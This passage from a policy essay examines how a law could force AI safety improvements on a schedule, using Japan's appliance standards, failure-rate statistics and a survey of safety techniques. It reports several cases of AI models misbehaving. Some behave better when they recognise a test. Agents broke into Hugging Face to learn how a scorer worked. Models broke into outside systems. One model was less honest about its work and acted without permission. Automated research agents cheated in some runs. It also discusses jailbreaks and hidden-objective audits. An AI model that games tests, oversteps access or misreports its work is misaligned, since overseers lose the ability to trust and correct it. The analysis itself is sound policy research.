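The regulator needs much less foresight here than under a calendar trigger, because most of the target comes from a product that already exists. It does need a reliable way to compare every product on the market. Manufacturers know the target and the date once a round is complete, but they can only guess at the next round.

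When the working group looks for the best product, it excludes some, such as those whose safety and reliability nobody has yet established and those that use a rare technology with an uncertain future. It may still consider their technology when it estimates future progress. The base of a target therefore rests on demonstrated techniques, and only the added improvement depends on expected progress. Regulators sometimes rely more on future progress, as they did for DVD players, where they set the target above the best product because they saw room for innovation.

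Targets also vary with the size of the product. A single figure for all televisions from 15 to 21 inches would be based on a 15-inch set, and no 21-inch set could meet it. Regulators therefore use formulas, such as 0.302*V* + 343 kilowatt-hours a year for one class of refrigerator with an adjusted volume of *V* litres. An AI regulator would probably want a limit that instead gets stricter as models become more powerful.

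Averaging a requirement across a manufacturer's products would also work badly for AI. Electricity saved by one appliance offsets electricity wasted by another, but a developer's safe models wouldn't offset a catastrophe caused by its dangerous one. Even for appliances, Siderius and Nakagami recommend replacing the average with a minimum for every product, because an inspector can't tell from one refrigerator whether its manufacturer meets an average.

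On the official measurements, most products beat their targets. The average new refrigerator used 647.3 kilowatt-hours a year before the programme and 290.3 in the 2004 target year, according to the Advisory Committee for Natural Resources and Energy's *Final Report by Electric Refrigerator Evaluation Standards Subcommittee*. That was a fall of 55.2 per cent, when regulators had assumed 30.5 per cent. Air conditioners only just passed, improving by 67.8 per cent against an assumed 66.1, according to ECCJ's *Final Summary Report by Air Conditioner Evaluation Standard*. Siderius and Nakagami suggest that the programme could have driven manufacturers hard or that the targets could have been too easy. It is not possible to tell which from these figures alone.

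The approach is a weak way to force invention. Siderius and Nakagami conclude that it is difficult to force innovation with standards based on products already on the market. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* likewise finds that Top Runner encourages incremental change, and adds that the best product is not always a good guide to what is feasible. If the safest AI model fails 1 time in 500, the next limit will be near 1 in 500, even if the public needs a limit of 1 in 8,000.

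Top Runner also depends on competition, because manufacturers who agreed to improve slowly would all face easier targets. Such an agreement is a greater worry in frontier AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say only five to ten American firms develop. A developer could also delay releasing a safer model until the regulator had finished its survey.

### A falling failure rate and a rising number of failures

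All three triggers can leave the public worse off if the law limits only the failure rate. Suppose developers barely meet the invented rule each year, models fail as often in use as in tests, and people give them a million tasks in 2028 and four times as many each year after that.

| Year | Permitted failure rate | Tasks | Failures at that rate | Rate that would hold failures at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
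| 2028 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2029 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2030 | 1 in 4,000 | 16 million | 4,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2031 | 1 in 8,000 | 64 million | 8,000 | 1 in 64,000 |

By 2031 the permitted failure rate per task is one-eighth of its 2028 level, but total failures have risen eightfold. Each year the rate halves while the number of tasks quadruples, so the number of failures, which is the rate multiplied by the number of tasks, doubles.

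Appliance regulators have the same difficulty. Siderius and Nakagami note that product standards do not control how many appliances people own, how large they are or how long they run. Japan's transformers missed their target because buyers switched to larger ones, which waste more electricity.

A legislature could instead fix the total and let the rate follow. If *B* is the number of failures it will accept in a year and *N* is the number of tasks in year *t*, the limit is

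*L*(*t*) = *B* / *N*(*t*).

Setting *B* to 1,000 gives the last column of the table. The formula can also account for failures becoming more serious as models gain access to more important systems. If *h*(*t*) is the average harm per failure relative to 2028, the limit becomes *B* / (*N*(*t*) × *h*(*t*)). If harm per failure doubled each year, the 2031 limit would be 1 in 512,000.

A limit that tightens as use grows is harder to plan for, because no developer knows in 2028 how much its models will be used in 2031. It is also awkward to administer. If the regulator relies on last year's usage count and use then grows fourfold, there will be four times as many failures as intended. If each developer gets its own allowance of failures, one with few customers would face almost no limit, and a large one could gain a second allowance by splitting in two. The law would need a maximum failure rate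 for all developers and a rule that treats related companies as one.

To follow capability instead, the law could halve the limit each time the best models gain *d* points on some agreed scale:

*L* = *L*₀ × (1/2)^((*C* − *C*₀)/*d*),

where *C* is the current score and *C*₀ and *L*₀ are the score and the limit in 2028. With *d* at 10 points, an increase of 30 points takes the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. If scores rise by 15 points a year, developers reach that limit in 2030, a year earlier than under the invented rule. If they rise by 5 points a year, developers have until 2034. The formula copes with fast and slow progress, but only if the scale keeps working as models improve.

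### Proving a low failure rate

If a model fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect result at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/*n*. A developer that has to prove a rate below 1 in 8,000 therefore needs about 24,000 tasks without a failure. For 1 in 64,000, it needs about 192,000. If each task takes an hour, the smaller test takes 1,000 days of running time. Developers can run tasks in parallel, so the greater burden is probably writing 24,000 different tasks.

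This test is much stricter than it appears from the limit. A model exactly at the limit, failing 1 time in 8,000, will pass only 5 per cent of the time. Even a model ten times safer will fail the test about one time in four, and a model has to fail less than once in about 470,000 tasks to pass 95 per cent of the time. A law could get the same confidence from a longer test that allows a few failures, for instance one failure in a test of about 38,000 tasks. It also has to limit retries. If a developer can repeat the test until its model passes, a model exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

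The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 240 tasks and rewords each of them 100 times, the 24,000 results may carry little more information than 240, which would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 80. The test may also omit some types of real task. If 1 in 100 real tasks is of an omitted type, and the model fails 1 in 50 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 5,000, well above the limit, however many clean results the test produces.

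Japan's refrigerators show how large the error can be. Regulators had measured the 55 per cent improvement with an official laboratory test. Saito (2010), in *What role do industry sector initiatives play in Energy Efficient policy development*, a presentation for the Japanese manufacturers' association, compares the results of that test with actual electricity use for four models:

| Model | Old test (kWh a year) | Actual use | Revised test |
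|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 725 | 724 |
| B | 380 | 581 | 522 |
| C | 180 | 522 | 463 |
| D | 270 | 793 | 733 |

The old test understated the refrigerators' electricity consumption by as much as two-thirds. It also misranked the models, since model D had the second-best test result but used the most electricity. The gap between tested and actual consumption was widest for the two models with inverters, which manufacturers had adopted to save energy. Four models are too few to establish how common this was, and Saito does not accuse anyone of designing for the test. But the Advisory Committee for Natural Resources and Energy told manufacturers to develop technology that suits the way people use refrigerators, not the measuring method.

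The test had exaggerated the improvement, but part of it was real. When the association monitored 30 households in late 2008, their new refrigerators used about 43 per cent less electricity than their old ones, despite being larger.

Unlike a refrigerator, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A true failure rate of 1 in 800 will then look like 1 in 8,000, and more tests of the same kind will only make the wrong figure more precise. The assumption that models behave better in tests they recognise has some experimental support. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models were less likely to withhold or distort information when they believed they were being tested.

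In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). This is another reason to doubt that a model will treat a test as ordinary work, though it isn't the same as behaving well only under observation. A regulator could disguise its tests as real tasks or examine samples of real use. Neither would justify applying 3/*n* unless the sample was representative and the examiners could spot the failures.

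### Tests that stop working

Even a good test may stop being useful while the law that names it is still in force. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, reported errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all of FrontierMath.

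Measurements of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, have reached a similar limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks.

Both measure capability, so a law would be most likely to use them as triggers. If a statute in July 2025 had imposed stricter duties at 50 per cent on Tier 4, the best models would have passed that point by September 2026, and the regulator could no longer have used the test to tell which of them were more capable. If the trigger were a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could reliably say whether a model had reached it. Tests are also corrected after they are published. If a statute names the original edition, the regulator has to keep using faulty problems, but if it names "the current edition", a private organisation can change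 the law by revising its questions.

Safety tests can also stop being informative. Once every developer reports no failures, a test cannot distinguish a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 from one that fails 1 time in a million. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks by then, which makes a perfect result weaker evidence of safety than it was at first. Siderius and Nakagami write that appliance standards also lose their guiding role when product performance rises dramatically, and they give computers and hard disks as examples.

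### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is an attractive trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and plan accordingly. Toner and Fist add that it is fairly easy to measure and spares small developers, who cannot afford the largest training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two prominent thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

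Neither figure measures how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no finding that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, used that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The same year, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind also improve when they use more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

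The computing operations used in training are getting harder to count. Post-training, the work that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, once used about 1 per cent of training compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Lawmakers would have to specify whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data or used in failed runs. If models keep learning while in use, lawmakers would also have to specify when training ends.

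A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous small models and, as computing gets cheaper, cover many ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a company's annual spending on AI research or on computing power. That avoids counting operations, but a spending threshold also becomes outdated, and it determines only which companies to regulate, not when their limits should tighten. Compute seems most useful as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator examines more closely.

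### Keeping the requirement current

A statute can avoid locking in a particular test by naming the required property and leaving the test to guidance. Congress could limit seriously harmful actions to 1 in 8,000 tasks, define such actions in general terms, and have an agency choose the test. Japan's Energy Conservation Law works much like this. It sets out manufacturers' duty but leaves the targets and measuring methods to ministerial notifications, so regulators could replace the refrigerator test without amending the statute.

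*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving even more open at first, starting with high-level principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules date quickly and encourage box-ticking. But a developer can hardly plan a five-year research programme around a duty to be "safe". A technology-forcing rule needs to set its numerical target early, even if the test comes later, and the target means little until developers know roughly what the test will involve.

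Changing the test can also make a limit stricter or looser without anyone announcing it. The average refrigerator's measured use rose from 290 kilowatt-hours a year in 2004 to 572 in 2005, almost certainly because regulators had switched to the revised test. If they had kept the old targets, manufacturers would have faced a far stricter standard. An AI regulator could loosen the rule by switching to an easier test, even if the limit in the statute stayed at 1 in 8,000. Before switching, it should run both tests on the same models, publish the results, and explain how the old limit converts into the new one.

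Scheduled reviews make it harder for a regulator to put off such changes. The Ecodesign Directive requires the EU to include a review date in each set of limits. The review usually comes after the last limit takes effect, but for lighting, electric motors and dishwashers the EU scheduled it earlier because it doubted whether smaller firms could comply in time. An earlier review is better suited to a projected technique because, as in the diesel case, the regulator can correct a bad forecast before firms have committed themselves.

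Reviews every few years would be too slow for AI. Top Runner's targets have lasted six years on average, about five times as long as Tier 4 took to go from launch to saturation. Japan starts a revision early if manufacturers meet a target well ahead of time. An AI law could require annual reviews and include a similar trigger, with an extra review within three months if any model scores above 80 per cent on a capability test or if several developers report no failures on a safety test. It should also state which limit applies if the regulator misses the deadline, so that firms can't avoid the next increase through delay. Every review gives firms another chance to argue for leniency, and Siderius and Nakagami note that EU limits generally loosen between the first proposal and the final regulation. A legislature could let the agency replace a test at any review but require published evidence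 before it relaxes the limit.

Hybrid triggers reduce reliance on any one measure. Toner and Fist suggest supplementing compute with test scores, development cost or the number of users. Adding a condition narrows coverage if a model must meet all of them, and widens it if meeting one is enough. Amendments to SB 1047 added a requirement that a model cost at least $100 million to train, which exempted cheaper models but did not extend the bill to o1-mini. The AI Act is broader because the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold based on its capabilities.

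The same approach can set the limit itself. A law could require developers to meet the strictest of three limits: the calendar limit, the limit that holds total failures constant, and a limit based on the best method anyone has demonstrated. For 2031, the calendar limit is 1 in 8,000 and the constant-failures limit is 1 in 64,000. If one developer had already shown that it could reach 1 in 20,000, the 1 in 64,000 limit would still apply, and every developer would depend on a technique not yet demonstrated. Developers could treat the calendar limit only as the loosest they might face. That makes planning harder than under a simple schedule, but it gives them some warning that meeting the calendar limit may not be enough.

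## The safety techniques a schedule would rest on

A limit of 1 in 8,000 has no effect until some technique can keep a model within it. Three questions from the diesel case apply to each candidate technique: is there a theoretical objection to it, can anyone list the remaining steps, and can industry plausibly finish them by the deadline? The answers depend mostly on whether the remaining work is engineering, whose pace people can roughly estimate, or discovery, where nobody knows the next step.

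### Interpretability that can detect hidden aims

A developer that wants to know whether its model has an aim it conceals cannot settle the matter by asking the model. Interpretability researchers try to find the answer in the model's internal numbers. This is hard because a model represents more concepts than it has artificial neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated ones. Researchers separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state *x* as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

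*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction in the model's internal space, and each *f* measures how active that direction is. Training pushes nearly all the *f* values to zero, so only a few directions explain any one state. Researchers label a direction by collecting passages that activate it, and check the label by strengthening the direction and watching how the model's behaviour changes.

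In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reports that the company had found over 30 million such features in a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Later work traces how features act on one another. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active and then one for Austin.

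A rule might let an auditor miss at most 1 hidden aim in 100. By the same arithmetic as for failure rates, the auditor would need to find the planted aim in every one of about 300 test models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a small version of this test. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, none of which knew the aim, then had three days to find it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model in ordinary ways, so the result is weak evidence of what interpretability would achieve alone. *AuditBench*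 (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour and used an AI agent as the investigator. Several tools that performed well by themselves did not help the agent much, and the most effective tools produced varied questions for the model instead of looking inside it.

Planted aims may also differ from those that training produces by accident. In 2026 Anthropic studied incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance remains challenging. Such audits use other methods besides interpretability, so this is evidence about all of those methods combined.

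A serious theoretical objection is that the dictionary never reproduces the internal state exactly, so a hidden aim could sit in the part it leaves out. An auditor can therefore report finding a hidden aim with more confidence than it can report that there is none. Some of the remaining steps are plain engineering, such as building larger dictionaries and automating the search for circuits. The most important step for a law is showing that a method that finds planted aims also finds natural ones, and nobody has a settled way to do that.

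### Safeguards that withstand determined misuse

Developers train models to refuse requests for help building weapons, and they screen conversations with classifiers, smaller models that flag dangerous requests and answers. A limit on failures per task is a poor standard for these safeguards because an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 24,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A better rule would specify the attacker, for example by requiring that a skilled team working for 1,000 hours fail to obtain usable instructions for a biological weapon.

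*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Against 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but they raised the cost of running the model by nearly a quarter. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly any forbidden question. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that added about 1 per cent to the running cost. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

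Outside testers have been less reassuring about the industry as a whole. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But they were getting harder to find. The expert time needed rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

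An agency could defend this kind of trend in court. Nobody has a theoretical reason to think attacks can't be made harder, and the next steps are familiar: better classifiers, quicker repair of known weaknesses and the removal of abusive accounts. A forecast that a hosted model will withstand 1,000 hours of skilled attack by 2029 might prove wrong, but it would extend a measured record. Test results couldn't support a promise that no attacker will ever succeed, because testers can find only the weaknesses they think of.

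The forecast also covers only models that run on the developer's own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its classifiers, because they are separate programs, and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Building safeguards that survive retraining by a capable opponent would require a new discovery.

### Protecting model weights from states

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as an open release, and the thief may be a professional. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, provides the standard scale for security against such theft. It describes 38 ways of stealing weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

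| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's people and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
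| SL5 | Top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

A developer moves up the scale by reducing the number of people and machines that can read the weights, guarding the hardware, and limiting how fast data can leave. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in under two days over a 100-megabit-a-second connection, but would need about six months at 1 megabit a second, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit is harder to apply to machines that must send answers to millions of customers.

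A rule could require SL5 by a set date. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community, a finding Anthropic later cited when it loosened its commitments. Almost no public measurements exist, because a company that tested itself against state-level attackers would have good reason to keep the results secret. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim they would stop a sophisticated state that specifically targeted the company.

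The best recent evidence is about keeping a model from getting out, rather than keeping thieves from getting in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes the company made after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It cut its training clusters off from the live internet, isolated each workload from the underlying computer, and used teams of its strongest models to look for gaps. Some of these measures would also hinder a thief. They would do less against an intelligence service that has recruited an employee or tampered with a chip before delivery.

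Yet this technique does fairly well on the legal questions. Governments have long kept valuable secrets on isolated machines, so the objection is to cost and inconvenience, and RAND has already listed most of the steps. Some steps, particularly secure hardware, still need research, but the goal of that research is known. The uncertainty is over who must act. A developer can't vet its staff with a government's powers or inspect a foreign chip factory, so a deadline that binds only developers would require them to finish work that others must partly do. Attackers will also have better AI by the deadline.

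### Safety cases for highly capable models

Each method so far addresses one danger. A safety case brings them together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the scope in which it holds, the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

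Their illustrative objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No test can show that directly, since 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to derive the figure from claims it can test. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails 1 time in 100, the combined rate is 1 in a million, provided the failures are independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password, the combined rate is about 1 in 1,000. Much of the work in a safety case is therefore looking for shared causes, including a model that can plan its way around several safeguards.

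A safety argument is easy to make for a weak model, because the developer only has to show that the model can't do the harm in question. Once a model can, the developer must argue that its safeguards would stop the harm or that the model won't attempt it. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for much more dangerous systems, and that finding out would take significant research into new techniques. Two years later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan were still rethinking the foundations of such arguments for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

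Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer in any industry, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics quoted in their paper think safety cases can create false assurance, because it is hard to write a good one or spot a bad one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI describes that as a goal to work towards, and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

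OpenAI's guidelines are more specific about process than about how safe a model has to be. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not internal or external deployment. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, stop further progress if that rate reached set levels, and keep tamper-proof records for investigators. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run. Research managers would be accountable in their performance reviews for the case and any incident. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

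By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it stood. Giving several managers a veto is a real check, though they all work for the firm that wants the run to go ahead. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, an independent third party typically reviews the safety case.

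A legislature could require safety cases by a fixed date, and developers would meet the deadline, since they would only have to write a document. A convincing case for a highly capable model would be harder to produce. Safety cases are uncontroversial in theory, and training reviewers and agreeing on a standard format are ordinary institutional work. But a safety case is only as good as the techniques it cites, and for a model that might conceal its aims, it would have to cite interpretability techniques that don't yet exist.

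### Mathematical guarantees of behaviour

A proof that a system satisfies a property for every possible input, including those no tester would think of, would remove the need for millions of tests. Such a proof is simple for a small calculation. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer through the network. The ranges usually widen with each layer, and in a large network they can become too wide to rule anything out.

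Proving that an AI model will do no serious harm requires a mathematical definition of serious harm, which is a bigger problem than the model's size. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a guarantee would need: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Engineers can write all three for a program that controls a valve, but for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people, the mathematical model of the world would have to include how people respond to what they read.

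The best recent numbers are for software written by AI. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Models have since improved at formal proof, so today's rates are probably higher.

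On this basis, a regulator could plausibly require that, from 2029, any AI-written program that controls part of the power grid come with a machine-checked proof. The proof would guarantee the program's behaviour, but not that of the model that wrote it. The theoretical objection to a guarantee for the model is that a proof holds only for the world described in its assumptions. Nobody can list the steps from a verified valve controller to a verified general-purpose assistant, so an agency that set a date for the latter would be guessing.

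### What dated forecasts have been worth

An AI agency that wanted forecasts from the industry itself, like GM's in the diesel case, would find a few.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that its new Superalignment team would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. This means getting AI far more capable than people to act as its operators intend. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

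This was more a broken plan than a failed prediction, because the four years end in July 2027 and the team did not last long enough to show whether the problem could be solved in that time. An agency should conclude only that a laboratory's date assumes the laboratory will keep funding the work, which it can stop doing at any time. A legal deadline would give it a reason to continue. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

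Amodei's essay gives two different dates for interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. The 2027 goal is a company target that covers only most problems, and a law about hidden aims would concern the ones it leaves out. Amodei argued against mandating interpretability tests at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

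It is not yet 2027, so nobody can say that the goal has failed, but the signs are mixed at best. Anthropic's audits missed the misalignment behind its 2026 incidents. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards narrower problems with measurable benefits. That work may well produce useful tools, but it is less ambitious than the "MRI for AI" that Amodei described.

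Forecasts of capability have done better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that September that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. A target is easier to hit when the company defines and grades it, but the contrast still casts some doubt on a schedule that assumes safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

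### Techniques can get worse

Engineers who had built a durable soot trap in 1985 could expect to build one in 1986. AI developers can't count on their safety methods in the same way, because a method that worked on one model may work less well on the next. OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had decreased. It then dropped the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the newer model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead with a task without permission.

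A developer might meet the 2029 limit with a demonstrated technique and find in 2030 that the technique no longer works on its best model. The legal test doesn't allow for this, because it treats development as a list of steps that an industry completes one after another. A rule would therefore have to treat a technique as demonstrated only for the models on which somebody has tested it.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI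 would start with monitoring because tracking behaviour gets harder as systems grow more capable.

The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Unlike most tests, perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions, but developers could compare scores only if they all used the same hidden text and divided it into words the same way. No comparable measure of monitoring is generally accepted yet, so a threshold of this kind would define precisely when the requirement applies but only vaguely what monitoring it requires.

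### The case for faster progress

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on automating alignment research, and work on the idea continued after the team disbanded. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help align their successors. In an August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and the agents made progress on all ten.

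For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then read the scores on a shared leaderboard and tried again. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score each method closed:

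share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method's score for each fault was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, so a method that did nothing on one test scored zero however well it did on the others. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before each run and rejected methods that copied a stronger model.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on a test the agents did not know about, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. Across seven of the faults, the best automated method beat the best idea from a group of 28 researchers, usually within a working day and at about $4 an hour in computing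 costs. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, whereas each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it got the early version to 65 per cent on an automated audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

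This is the best available evidence that some safety research can go much faster than it used to. But mitigating a fault does not bring failures close to the rates in the invented rule. If a model behaves well in 60 per cent of test cases and a method closes 85 per cent of the gap, the model then behaves well in 94 per cent and still fails 6 times in 100. To reach 1 failure in 1,000 from the same starting point, a method would have to close 99.75 per cent of the gap. The tests couldn't have confirmed such a rate, because they averaged about 200 questions, and a perfect score on 200 questions shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 67.

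The improvements may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted those methods because their check could not distinguish a drop from chance unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. They also found suspected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these cases were repeat runs of the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

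The choice of problem matters more for the law. All ten faults already had public tests, so an agent could try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that worked best. Chen and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. They expect harder faults to show up only in work that lasts for days, where each experiment is slow, and they worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. This kind of automation speeds up engineering, but it would help with discovery only if somebody first found a way to recognise success, which is still lacking for hidden aims. A legislature that wants an early deadline might therefore get more from paying for good tests than from setting an earlier date.

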